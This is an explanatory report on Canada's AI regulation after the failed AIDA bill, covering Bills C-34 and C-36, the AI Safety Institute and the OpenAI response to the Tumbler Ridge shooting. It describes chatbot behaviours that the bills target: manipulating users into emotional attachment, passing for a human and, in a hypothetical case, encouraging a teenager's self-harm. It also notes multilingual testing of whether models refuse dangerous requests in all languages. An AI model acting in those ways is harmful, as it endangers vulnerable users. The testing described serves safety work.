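# Canadian AI regulation under the Carney government, after the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

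## The failed AI bill and the new AI minister

Canada has no general law on artificial intelligence. The federal government introduced one, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), in June 2022. It would have set requirements for AI systems across much of the private economy, but it died in Parliament in January 2025, as Justin Trudeau prepared to step down as prime minister. Mark Carney, who took over that March and won the election of 28 April, appointed the country's first minister for AI. His government has since dealt with AI through separate bills on online safety and privacy. The law firm DLA Piper, writing for Legal 500 (2026), found no sign in the national AI strategy of June 2026 that the government plans to revive AIDA.

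The details of the failed bill still matter because much of the dispute over whether Canada should try again comes from disagreement about what was wrong with it.

### How AIDA would have worked

AIDA was the third of three proposed acts in Bill C-27, according to the *Bill C-27 summary* from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department for industry. Part 1 would have replaced the privacy rules in the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), Canada's federal privacy law for business since 2001. Part 2 would have created a tribunal with a role in deciding privacy penalties. Unlike the privacy parts, AIDA did not update an existing law, but because all three were in one bill, they would pass or fail together.

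AIDA's duties fell on businesses. It exempted federal institutions, along with anything under the control of the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies, and it covered only trade across provincial or national borders. A business was responsible for an AI system if it designed or developed the system, offered it for use or managed its operation. Under the text reproduced, with later changes, in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023), each of these businesses had to work out whether its system was "high-impact". If it was, the business had to find and reduce the risks of harm or biased output, check that its measures worked, keep records, publish a plain-language description and tell the minister about any material harm. Harm meant an individual's physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss. Biased output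 meant unjustified adverse treatment on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race or sex.

The original bill defined high-impact systems as those that met criteria in regulations, which the cabinet would write after Parliament passed the act. In 2023 the government published a guide to its intentions, *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*. It named some systems of interest, including tools that screen people for jobs or credit, biometric identification, online recommendation systems and self-driving cars. It also gave a timetable for the first regulations: six months of consultation, twelve of drafting, three more of consultation and three before they took effect. On that schedule, the act would not have bound anyone before 2027, even if the bill had passed on the day it died.

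The guide works through a case with several parties, illustrated here with a hiring tool. A university researcher publishes a model but has no obligations under AIDA, because the work is not commercial and a model alone is not a complete system. Firm A trains the model on its own data to rank job applicants and sells the result, so it must test the tool, build in safeguards and document the limits. Firm B uses the tool to hire, and must stay within those limits, monitor the results and publish a description. If the tool marks down women, Firm A is responsible for failures in development and Firm B only for failures in operation. AIDA gave the rejected applicant no individual right to complain or sue.

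A business that broke these duties, or that obstructed or misled the authorities, risked a fine of up to $10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater. AIDA also set out three criminal offences. The first was using personal information in AI while knowing or believing that it came from a crime. The second was knowingly or recklessly releasing a system likely to cause serious harm, and the third was releasing a system with intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss. The second and third applied only if the harm or loss occurred. These offences carried fines of up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue, and an individual could go to prison for up to five years less a day. The bill also allowed administrative penalties, which a regulator can impose without a prosecution, but left their size to regulations.

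The bill made the minister of innovation, science and industry responsible for enforcement. The minister could order an audit, or order a company to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The minister could also designate a senior official of the same department as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner and delegate powers to that person, but the original text did not require this.

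### The 2023 amendments and the end of the bill

François-Philippe Champagne, then the responsible minister, sent a long set of amendments to the House of Commons industry committee on 28 November 2023. They replaced the open definition of a high-impact system with a list of seven uses:

- decisions about employment
- decisions about who gets a service, at what cost and in what order
- biometric identification, and the use of biometrics to judge behaviour or state of mind
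- the moderation and ranking of content on online platforms
- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies
- policing

The cabinet could add or remove uses by regulation. Medical devices were not on the list because the Food and Drugs Act already regulated them, as ISED (2023) explained in notes to the amendments.

The amendments also set out duties for general-purpose systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Before first offering one, a provider would have had to assess foreseeable harms, reduce them, test whether the measures worked, make best efforts to let people recognise the output as AI-generated, and have an outside assessor check compliance. An operator who found that the system had caused serious harm would have had to shut it down until better safeguards were in place, and report to the commissioner. The definition set no threshold of size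 or capability, so the same section would have covered all general-purpose models unless regulations later distinguished between them. A separate rule would have required any AI system, high-impact or not, to come with a prompt notice to people who might otherwise think they were talking to a human.

None of this became law. Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022) shows that the House approved the bill in principle in April 2023 and that the committee then held 34 meetings on it, the last on 26 September 2024. The committee had not finished its work when, on 6 January 2025, Trudeau announced his resignation and the governor general prorogued Parliament at his request. Prorogation ends a parliamentary session, and government bills that have not passed die with it unless the House agrees to revive them in the next one. The spring election ruled out a revival. Prorogation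 formally ended the bill, but by then the committee had gone more than three months without a meeting on it.

### Four complaints, with different remedies

Critics attacked AIDA from several directions, and a cure for one complaint could do nothing for another, or make it worse.

Critics first attacked the act for being vague. In the Commons on 7 March 2023, the Green Party leader, Elizabeth May, pointed out that the definition of a high-impact system relied on regulations nobody had written. "When will we know what the bill means?" she asked, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The lawyer Barry Sookman, in *AIDA Companion Document*, described unease among MPs and the public that the act was "nothing but a shell of a bill". Better drafting can fix vagueness, and the 2023 amendments largely did so for the act's scope, but they did much less to clarify the duties it imposed. The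 cabinet would still have decided how to carry out a risk assessment, which human oversight features a system needed and who qualified as an outside assessor.

Redrafting AIDA could not answer the complaint about consultation, so the critics who raised it wanted the government to start again with an open process. On 14 February 2024 a witness told the committee that AIDA was "anti-democratic" because the government had introduced it without consulting the public (transcript on openparliament.ca). Andrew Clement, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Toronto, used public records to count whom the government had met about Bill C-27. BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation* reports that he found 216 businesses and industry groups (about 85% of the total), 28 academic organisations and nine civil society groups. The committee also heard that the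 government had not consulted First Nations and that they would contest the law in court (openparliament.ca).

Others objected that AIDA would have made ISED's minister responsible for policing the AI industry, which the department also promotes. ISED acknowledged that some people saw a conflict of interest. Its amendments would have given the commissioner powers to demand documents, enter business premises, test systems and carry out audits. But the commissioner would still have worked inside the department, and only the minister could have ordered a company to fix a fault or withdraw a system. Fully addressing the objection would have required a body outside the department with the power to issue its own orders.

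Large companies said that AIDA was too demanding. A witness from one of them told the committee on 7 February 2024 that it went well beyond the European Union's AI Act, then the most stringent proposal anywhere. According to openparliament.ca, the witness said that big firms could afford to comply but might withhold some products from Canada, and that the Canadian AI industry would suffer. A lighter or narrower law would address these objections. The witness had an obvious interest in one, and the comparison with the EU act fails at least on penalties, since that act allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. In later testimony, also on openparliament.ca, another witness called AIDA's oversight "predominantly light-touch" and noted that the seven uses mostly concerned decisions about people, although AI in factories can be dangerous too. Still, the industry complaint points to a real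 difficulty in repairing AIDA, because the sections that clarified its duties also lengthened them.

### A minister for AI

On 13 May 2025 Carney named Evan Solomon, a former journalist newly elected in Toronto, as Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. AI had previously fallen largely under the industry portfolio, as paNOW's *Former journalist Evan Solomon named first-ever federal AI minister* (2025) reported. Mélanie Joly now held that portfolio. Experts welcomed the new post but had many questions about how Solomon and other ministers would divide responsibility for digital policy, according to a longer version of the same wire story in Darpan Magazine.

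Solomon did not get a separate department. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2026) shows that when he testified on AI regulation in February 2026, the senior official who accompanied him came from the Department of Industry. The same official had also appeared before MPs with Joly. Solomon leads on AI strategy and on privacy law for business, and is responsible for the federal development agency for Southern Ontario. Much of the law that affects AI is outside his responsibilities. Health Canada, under the health minister, approves medical devices. The Treasury Board sets the rules for the federal government's own automated decisions. The Privacy Commissioner, who enforces PIPEDA, is independent of ministers.

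Solomon gave his first speech as minister in Ottawa on 10 June 2025. He said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and that his own regulatory focus would be data protection and privacy. Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* (2025) also quotes him as saying the old bill was "not gone", though the government would have to re-examine it. He argued that international constraints had not worked because "the United States and China have no desire to buy into any constraint". BetaKit reported that he called it a "waste of time" to conduct a long study that ended with Canada devising its own rules and going it alone.

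Solomon made his clearest statement on AIDA on 23 June 2025, when he told Hemmadi (2025) that the government would not reintroduce it wholesale (*Liberals won't reintroduce old AI law but will address copyright issues*). The government was, however, considering which parts of AIDA to revive and working on a new regulatory framework that would cover copyright. It would consult on new rules before introducing them. Solomon told technology executives the same day that "we can't have no regulation and have the Wild West". By the autumn he was hinting at new AI laws while promising to avoid policy that would "choke off" innovators, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon teases new AI laws*.

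These remarks rule out only AIDA as it stood and a purely Canadian set of rules. Solomon could still revive parts of the act or write a different general AI statute, though he promised neither. His refusal to act alone may constrain him more than his rejection of AIDA. A month before the Ottawa speech, the law professor Michael Geist (2025) had written that the minister faced a dilemma, because following the European model risked losing companies and capital to the United States, while following the American one could leave Canada without an effective response to real harms. If neither the United States nor China would accept limits, as Solomon said, Europe was the main partner left.

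### The law that applied in the meantime

AIDA's death did not leave AI unregulated. It left AI to older laws, most of which were not written with AI in mind.

PIPEDA applies when a business covered by the act uses personal information to train or run an AI system. The law firm Miller Thomson (2026) explains that companies interpret the act's broad principles for themselves and that the Privacy Commissioner's findings under it are not binding. Legal 500 reports that PIPEDA complaints of all kinds, not only those about AI, rose by 109% in 2025–26.

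Human rights law forbids discrimination whether a person or a program makes the decision, and consumer law covers unsafe products. But the Government of Canada conceded in its guide to AIDA that people may never learn that a biased system has affected them. The job applicant from the earlier example could bring a human rights complaint only after learning or suspecting what the software had done. AIDA would have required Firm A to look for the bias before selling the tool, and no general federal law has since imposed that duty.

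Some sectors do require checks before release. "You can't develop an AI medical device and just release it," Solomon said in Vancouver in November 2026, answering a question from Jäger (*Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*, 2026). That is true, but medical devices are unusually well regulated. The government itself argued for AIDA on the grounds that many sensitive uses of AI fall under no sectoral regulator.

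Provincial law fills a few of the gaps. Quebec requires businesses to tell people when a decision about them is fully automated, and since January 2026 Ontario has required larger employers to say in public job postings when they use AI to screen applicants.

The federal government had only a voluntary code for how companies develop and manage the most capable generative models. ISED published the code in September 2023 as a stopgap until AIDA took effect. The government wiki GCcollab lists it with an implementation guide for managers. Companies that sign the code commit to goals such as safety, fairness, transparency and human oversight, and to measures such as adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The code sets no legal penalty for companies that break it.

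## Separate bills on chatbots and privacy in place of one AI law

AIDA would have been a general AI law, setting duties for AI systems across many sectors. The Carney government has instead chosen targeted legislation, with separate laws that each deal with one kind of harm or service. A targeted law can be precise because its drafters know which harm they want to prevent, but this approach leaves out any harm that no bill covers. The two bills that matter most for AI are Bill C-34, on social media and chatbots, and Bill C-36, on privacy.

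### How the government reached this choice

Solomon appointed a 28-member task force to advise on a new AI strategy and held a public consultation in autumn 2025, which drew more than 11,000 submissions. He had planned to publish the strategy by the end of that year, but it came out on 4 June 2026 as *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, better known by its subtitle, AI for All.

In it, the government promised to "modernize consumer privacy legislation" and "introduce online safety laws", but it did not promise a law on AI itself. It planned softer measures for AI products: a certification program to help people identify trustworthy products, support for technical standards, work on watermarks for AI-generated content, and more money for the federal AI safety institute.

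In its strategy, the Government of Canada expects AI to make "consequential decisions about Canadians' lives in hiring, lending, healthcare, and public services", which is close to AIDA's list of high-impact uses. Neither of the promised laws is mainly about such decisions, even though the strategy describes them as a risk.

Critics said the strategy lacked detail and dates, which is a fair complaint about its safety chapter. The government aimed to get 60% of businesses using AI by 2034 and to create up to 250,000 jobs through adoption by 2031, but it set no dates for its safety measures. The two bills did follow quickly, on 10 and 15 June. In September 2026, the government's approach to data centres was a set of voluntary principles.

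### What Bill C-34 would require of chatbots

Marc Miller, the minister of Canadian identity and culture, sponsors Bill C-34, so the government's most direct rules for AI come from a minister other than Solomon. Under Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), the text of the bill, a chatbot service is an AI system that meets five conditions:

- it communicates over the internet
- the public in Canada can reach it through a website or app
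- it converses in natural language, with adaptive, human-like responses
- people could use it, over several interactions or sessions, to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as a friendship, a romance or therapy
- nobody has fully scripted its responses in advance

The fourth condition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its maker intended. ChatGPT would presumably qualify because some people treat it as a friend, even though many use it only for work. A bank's scripted help bot would fail the last condition. The cabinet could also exempt systems that serve only a purpose named in regulations.

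The act's main duties would apply to a chatbot that meets the definition only if it also has a "significant number of users" or the cabinet designates it as posing a significant risk of harm to people in Canada. The cabinet would set the user threshold later.

Operators of regulated chatbots would then have a duty to protect children, defined as anyone under 18. They would have to build in any design features the regulations prescribe, and check users' ages if they had reason to suspect that the service gave access to pornography. The bill's best-known measure, a ban on accounts for people under 16, applies only to social media.

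Most of the substantive requirements fall under a second duty, to act responsibly. An operator would need adequate measures against the risk that its chatbot communicates harmful content. The term covers seven things: intimate content shared without consent, content that sexually victimises children, content that induces a child to self-harm, content used to bully a child, hatred, incitement to violence, and terrorism or violent extremism. The operator would also have to guard against harmful behaviour by the chatbot, which includes passing for a human, posing as a licensed professional while giving advice, encouraging self-harm or serious violence, and manipulating the user into an emotional attachment that may cut them off from other people. Neither list includes ordinary fraud or bad medical advice from a chatbot that does not claim to be a doctor, though regulations could add new types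 of behaviour.

The duty to be transparent would require an operator to prepare a digital safety plan that assesses its own risks, describes its safeguards, explains how it measures whether they work and summarises any research it has done on harms. The operator would give the plan to the regulator and publish a version without trade secrets. It would also have to disclose any criteria it uses for telling police about a user who may kill or seriously injure someone. The regulator would have to publish guidelines on when operators should alert the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but the bill's chatbot sections do not require these alerts.

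### The objection that the bill leaves too much for later

Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, objects that the government has left dozens of key issues to future regulations. During the House debate, one MP replied that settling them all in the bill would make it 1,500 pages long, a claim Geist calls implausible.

The reply is weak on the point that matters most for AI, which is how many users a chatbot needs before the bill applies to it. The bill could state that minimum in one line, and without it no company can tell from the bill whether its chatbot will be regulated. A better defence is that a new chatbot can gain millions of users in a few months, and the cabinet can change a regulation faster than Parliament can amend an act. That supports giving the cabinet power to adjust the number, but it does not explain why the bill contains no starting figure.

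Critics made a similar complaint about AIDA, but the amended AIDA defined its scope more clearly than companies' duties. Bill C-34 is fairly specific about chatbot operators' duties but vague about which operators they apply to.

At committee, most of the argument has been about social media. The age ban could take effect before the regulator is ready to grant exemptions to platforms with adequate safeguards, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary advised MPs to delay the ban until the regulator can vet the platforms' safety plans. The Conservatives object to the definition of hatred and want the stricter criminal-law test. The Canadian Bar Association's *The Safe Social Media Act falls short on kids’ online safety* calls for amendments to protect children's distinct rights.

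### What Bill C-36 would change for automated decisions

Solomon's own bill would enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) notes that it is the third attempt in six years to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules; the two earlier bills died in Parliament. The law firm Gowling WLG points out that the bill contains no AI statute but regulates automated decision systems, which it defines broadly enough to include simple rules and statistical formulas as well as neural networks.

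Organisations would have to be open about using such systems for significant decisions about people, CFJC Today reports. If a system makes a prediction, recommendation or decision that could have "a legal or similarly significant effect" on someone, that person could ask for an explanation. The organisation would have to identify the type and source of the personal information it used and the main factors behind the result. The person could then make a written case to an employee with the power to review the decision.

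Little of this is new, since Bill C-27 also included a right to an explanation, according to the Library of Parliament's summary. Gowling WLG says the right is harder to use under Bill C-36, because the earlier version required only a "significant impact". The larger change is that Bill C-36 has no equivalent of the duties that AIDA, which was part of Bill C-27, placed on companies that built and ran AI systems.

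The bill also includes a right to deletion. CFJC Today quoted Solomon as saying it would give people "more power to require companies to delete personal information they should no longer hold". On that description, people could not have whatever they like deleted. A rejected job applicant might use the right to remove an old file, but it would not help her contest the rejection.

Another part of the bill could limit how companies use AI to influence customers. The bill would let companies collect, use or disclose personal information without consent if they had a legitimate interest that outweighed the foreseeable harm to the person and had first documented a privacy assessment. They could not rely on this exception to influence someone's behaviour or decisions. Gowling WLG concludes that targeted advertising and personalised pricing would in effect need express consent. The strategy had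 promised action on "surveillance pricing", in which a seller uses personal data to decide how much to charge each customer. The limit on the exception would deliver that action, though The Next Web's *Canada wants to stop companies from using your data* criticises the lack of detail.

### One regulator for both laws

Bill C-34 would create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce its rules. Bill C-36 would also make the commission responsible for privacy in the private sector and rename it the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada. Bill C-36 therefore relies on a regulator that only Bill C-34 would create.

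The cabinet would appoint the commission's five full-time members and name one of them Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner. According to Gowling WLG, this commissioner would investigate complaints and could issue a notice proposing a penalty and an order. The company could ask the full commission to review the notice, and then appeal to the Federal Court. Bill C-27 would have added a separate tribunal, but Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation* confirms that the new bill drops it.

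The existing Privacy Commissioner would lose authority over private business but still oversee how federal institutions handle personal information. Companies would face a new regulator much more powerful than the Commissioner, who works largely as an ombudsman, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *The most significant change to Canada's private sector privacy legislation*.

This design addresses the conflict-of-interest complaint about AIDA, because the proposed digital regulator would be separate from the industry department and could issue binding orders. Some critics still doubt its independence. The digital rights group OpenMedia urged the heritage committee in November to strengthen that independence, as Schuler reports in *OpenMedia to CHPC*. The regulator would also have to weigh economic growth and innovation when enforcing the privacy act. This is reasonable for a regulator of business,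 but it brings back some of the conflict that critics saw in AIDA.

### Could the fines reach billions?

Solomon has promised "billions of dollars in fines". Under both bills the regulator could impose a penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of a company's gross global revenue, whichever is greater. For the most serious offences under Bill C-36, a court could impose a fine of up to $25 million or 5%. AIDA would have set the same ceilings.

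Meta reported revenue of about US$164.5 billion for 2024. Three percent of that is about US$4.9 billion and 5% is about US$8.2 billion, so the promise holds arithmetically for a company of that size. Few companies are that large, since a business needs global revenue of more than $33 billion for 3% to reach $1 billion. For any business with revenue below about $333 million, the ceiling is $10 million.

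The 5% tier would also be hard to reach. Gowling WLG gives the examples of a company that knowingly hides a data breach, uses de-identified data to identify people, or defies an order from the commission. A company that failed to explain an automated decision would face the 3% ceiling unless it then ignored an order.

For chatbots and social media, the maximum penalty could in theory rise well above 3%, because Bill C-34 treats each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation. But the bill also defines the purpose of penalties as compliance rather than punishment, requires the regulator to consider a company's ability to pay, and excuses a company that exercised due diligence to prevent the violation. These provisions make a penalty near the maximum unlikely except for a large company that persistently refuses to comply.

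### A rejected job applicant

Suppose Firm B uses Firm A's hiring tool, the example from the discussion of AIDA. The tool marks down women, and Firm B rejects a woman who applied for a job.

Whether Bill C-36 would help her depends first on what kind of employer Firm B is. PIPEDA covers job applicants' information only at federally regulated employers such as banks, airlines and telephone companies, because the provinces regulate most employment. The new act would apply in a similar way, according to Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026). If Firm B is a restaurant chain, the act would probably not entitle her to an explanation from it. Firm A, which handles her data as a commercial service, might still have some privacy duties.

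If Firm B is a bank, she can ask why the tool ranked her low. A rejection would probably count as a "similarly significant effect", because the European Union's data protection regulation uses nearly the same test and gives online recruiting as an example. If the bank replies that a two-year gap in her employment was a main factor, she can explain to an employee who is able to review the decision that she was on parental leave. If the bank refuses to explain, she can complain to the new commissioner and sue for damages once the regulator has established a violation.

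If the bank explains itself fully and stands by the result, it would seem to have met its duty to explain, even if the tool is biased. She would have to complain about the bias to a human rights body, though she would at least have evidence, which applicants today often lack.

AIDA would have applied earlier, placing duties on Firm A before the sale and on Firm B during use. Those duties would have protected applicants who never asked for an explanation or never knew that software had ranked them. Losing that protection matters a great deal because a biased hiring tool can reject thousands of people, few of whom are likely to ask why.

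### A teenager and a chatbot

Suppose a 15-year-old talks to a companion chatbot every night. She tells it that she wants to hurt herself, and it encourages her.

If the chatbot is a regulated service, Bill C-34 requires the operator's safeguards to make it interrupt the conversation and direct her to a crisis service as soon as she expresses the intention. The crisis service must suit the situation, be available at that moment and let her talk to a human being. The operator must also have adequate measures against the risk that the chatbot will encourage self-harm or produce content that induces a child to harm herself. If the chatbot continued the conversation and encouraged her, that would be strong evidence that the operator had met neither requirement.

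Her parents could report the exchange to the company, which would have to acknowledge the report. They could also make a submission to the regulator, which could then order the company to fix its safeguards and could impose a penalty on it. The family would receive none of the money, and the bill gives them no new right to sue. Its formal complaint process, which can end in an order to block content, covers only sexual content involving children and intimate images on social media.

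The bill's obvious weakness is its user threshold. Small companion apps may be riskier than the large chatbots, which attract more public scrutiny, but a small app would have none of these duties until the cabinet designated it. If the cabinet waited for evidence of harm before designating an app, the bill would not protect the first children affected.

AIDA, as amended, had no such threshold. Its rules for general-purpose systems, including the outside check before release and the shutdown after serious harm, would have applied even to the system behind a small companion app, and its criminal offences might have too. Bill C-34's chatbot sections require no outside check before release. But AIDA never specified what a chatbot should do when a user talks about suicide, and such a rule may matter more for a teenager in a crisis than an assessment completed months earlier.

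### The bills in Parliament

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Griffin (2026) reported in *‘Waiting too long’* on 23 October that young people were among those calling for a stronger Bill C-34 ahead of its second reading, the debate on a bill's general principles. The House debated the bill over three days that month and sent it to the heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. By 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year. Miller repeatedly told the committee that he was "open to amendments", though MediaPolicy.ca doubts that he meant it. The Liberals now have a majority, so they can pass the bill without other parties' support.

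Bill C-36 has moved more slowly. In late August, Parliament's record listed it as awaiting debate at second reading, and Gowling WLG expected that debate to begin in the fall. Max Jarvie, a lawyer in Montreal, told Canadian HR Reporter that he was "fairly confident" the bill would pass relatively soon because the government has a majority.

Neither law would take effect as soon as it passed. The cabinet would decide when Bill C-34's rules start to apply. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) gives about 2030 as the likely date for the privacy act to take effect, citing an estimate by Geist.

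## The Canadian AI Safety Institute and what it can require of companies

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI), which the Trudeau government launched in November 2024, is the federal body that comes closest to testing advanced AI. Safety institutes study AI systems, test them and give advice. Unlike a regulator, CAISI cannot demand documents, order a company to fix a product or penalise a refusal, so a company can decline its requests without breaking the law. Bill C-34's chatbot rules would not require companies to submit their models to outside tests before release, and Bill C-36 is about personal information.

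### No power to compel

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI) appears to have no legal power over companies. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing prepared for Solomon, describes an office inside the department that coordinates policy, arranges research and works with foreign institutes. CAISI's website lists research, joint testing and guidance. Neither source mentions a power to demand access to a model, publish findings over a company's objection or stop a release, though neither expressly rules one out. A federal office needs legal authority to compel a private company, and Parliament has passed no act giving CAISI that authority.

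CAISI could test products already on the market, such as the public version of ChatGPT, much as a customer might, and publish what it found. But it needs a company's help to test an unreleased model or to read internal records of how staff deal with dangerous users, and the company can set conditions, including on what CAISI may publish. If CAISI found a serious danger before a model's launch, it could warn the company and the minister, but the company could still release the model.

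AIDA was still before a Commons committee when CAISI opened, and it died less than two months later. If it had passed, the department that has CAISI's scientists would also have had the bill's legal powers.

Bill C-34 would give new powers to the proposed digital regulator rather than to CAISI. The section headings in the Parliament of Canada's text of the bill mention consultation with the telecommunications regulator, the Privacy Commissioner and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but not CAISI. The digital regulator could presumably still ask CAISI for technical help.

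### Structure and money

CAISI's office at ISED leads policy and international work, but most of the research happens elsewhere. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which ran the earlier national AI strategy, funds projects led by outside scientists. The National Research Council, the federal government's research agency, handles government-directed projects.

The government gave CAISI an initial $50 million over five years. *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2024) reported that $27 million would go to CIFAR, partly to help the national AI institutes in Edmonton, Toronto and Montreal hire safety scientists. That leaves $23 million, or less than $5 million a year, for everything else, including the National Research Council's projects and CAISI's office.

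In June 2026, the government announced a further $50 million for CAISI alongside its AI for All strategy, doubling the original commitment. The money could pay for more staff and tests, but it does not change what CAISI can require of companies.

### What CAISI has done

CIFAR announced ten grants for high-risk research in June 2025, on subjects such as misinformation and models that follow human values. Two longer collaborations followed in November. One studies AI-generated content that enters the justice system, and the other tries to reduce models' bias against the dialects of linguistic minorities. The National Research Council's 13 projects include work on detecting deepfakes, making robots safer and understanding the risks of autonomous AI agents. Researchers can do much of this work without privileged access to any company's models.

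CAISI also tests models with its counterparts abroad, through a network of institutes from ten jurisdictions. Singapore and the United Kingdom led tests of models in several languages, and CAISI contributed work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. These tests can show whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English will answer it in a language its developer checked less carefully. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, CAISI and its partners published results from joint testing and an inventory of tools for assessing risk. CAISI and Australia lead the network's research on AI-generated content and published an agenda for it in July 2025.

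The same month, CAISI signed a $1 million partnership with the UK AI Security Institute to fund research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The sum is small, but it lets CAISI support work on advanced AI without running a large laboratory. CAISI published its first blog post in July 2026, about 20 months after its launch. The post gives non-binding advice on what evaluators should report about their tests so that other people can understand and trust the results.

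CAISI is known to have a memorandum of understanding with one Canadian developer, Toronto-based Cohere. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists it among the institute's partnerships for safety research and testing. Such memorandums usually record the parties' intentions without binding them.

Melika Carroll, Cohere's head of global government affairs, told Hemmadi in 2024 that testing takes startups time and resources, so they would be more likely to take part if it focused on matters customers care about, such as privacy, security and bias. That is a sensible commercial position, but voluntary testing on those terms could neglect risks to other people. A bank buying a chatbot has good reason to ask whether it leaks data, but much less reason to pay for a test of whether it would help someone build a weapon.

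### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

CAISI's most public assignment arose from an attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself. Later that month The Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT the previous June without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Solomon. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to police. They banned it but did not identify "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. Osman (2026) reports in *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that employees had considered alerting Canadian police.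 The attacker also used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

The messages reportedly included references to gun violence. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that, as of early March, OpenAI had not shown them or ChatGPT's replies to the public or the Canadian government. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge how serious the warning signs were, and it is harder still to know whether calling the police eight months before the attack would have prevented it.

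British Columbia's chief coroner has announced an inquest that will consider the role of AI, CKOM reported. The families of seven victims sued OpenAI in California in April, alleging negligence (Sagan, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge victims' families sue OpenAI*). On 4 December, The Logic reported that a US judge had ordered the release of ChatGPT records in the litigation.

### What OpenAI agreed to show

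Solomon summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa in late February, and he and other ministers threatened to change the law if the company did not improve. In a letter two days after the meeting, O'Leary promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and referrals to local help for people in distress. She said OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for contacting police, so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be reported. She added that the company would have reported the attacker's first account under the new criteria. Solomon replied that the letter lacked a detailed plan for keeping these commitments, according to Global News.

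On 4 March, Solomon held a video call with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He asked the company to apply the new criteria to cases it had previously flagged and tell the RCMP about any it should have reported. He also wanted a report on OpenAI's new systems for identifying high-risk users and people who repeatedly break its rules. Solomon said Altman had agreed to all of this, but a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm to BetaKit that OpenAI would review the old cases.

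It was never quite clear what CAISI would examine. Solomon said he would ask it "to examine OpenAI's model" (quoted in Ernst, *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*), while BetaKit reported that CAISI would examine the report on the company's new systems. On 10 April, Solomon said CAISI had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols", according to Karadeglija (2026), *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*. "Protocols" most naturally means the rules by which OpenAI detects, reviews and reports dangerous users, and does not obviously include the inner workings of a model or anybody's conversations.

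CAISI could test the model to learn how ChatGPT responds to someone who describes a planned attack, and read the protocols to learn when reviewers are supposed to call the police. To find out whether reviewers follow those rules, it would need records of past cases, including the ones they decided not to report. By OpenAI's account, the crucial decision in June 2025 was a human judgment about whether one case met the threshold, so the rules alone would leave out much of what CAISI needed to check.

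The police did not have to depend on goodwill in this way. OpenAI voluntarily told them it had found two accounts, but a judge then ordered it to produce the records within 14 days, according to CFJC Today's *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026). But police get such orders to investigate suspected crimes, so the orders are of little use for checking a company's safeguards before anyone is hurt.

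In April Solomon also said that CAISI was working on a report and promised that "we will get accountability". By early December 2026 the report did not appear to have come out, and CAISI's main web page does not list one. CAISI may have advised Solomon privately, since in his March statement he mentioned only technical advice to his office. If so, the public still cannot tell whether CAISI thought OpenAI's changes were adequate.

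### Would Bill C-34 require a call to the police?

The bill's chatbot sections, as introduced, would not require operators to contact police, but would require them to disclose any criteria they use for doing so. An operator would report to the regulator how many times it contacted police, which agencies it contacted and the circumstances. The public version of its safety plan would leave out the circumstances.

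In June 2025 OpenAI could have done all this, and directed the attacker to a crisis service as the bill would require, without telling the police about the account. The figures would not have shown its decision not to tell them, because they count only the cases a company refers, not those it considers referring but doesn't. The chatbot sections also do not specifically require operators to detect banned users who open new accounts.

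The cabinet might be able to fill the gap without a new act, because the bill would let it prescribe further measures for when a user expresses an intention to harm someone. That wording looks broad enough to cover a duty to alert police.

Geist told BetaKit that lower, mandatory reporting standards could harm privacy, and that people would not want Google to monitor their emails and report on them. The technology commentator Amber Mac rejected the comparison with email because chatbots are designed to be agreeable and persuasive. That is a good reason to hold companies responsible for what their chatbots say, but it does not answer the privacy objection. A person who confides a violent fantasy to a chatbot, with no plan to act on it, could still have to explain it to the police. If the regulator also required figures on the cases companies decided not to refer, it could learn more about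 their thresholds without forcing them to report more people.

### Whether CAISI needs powers

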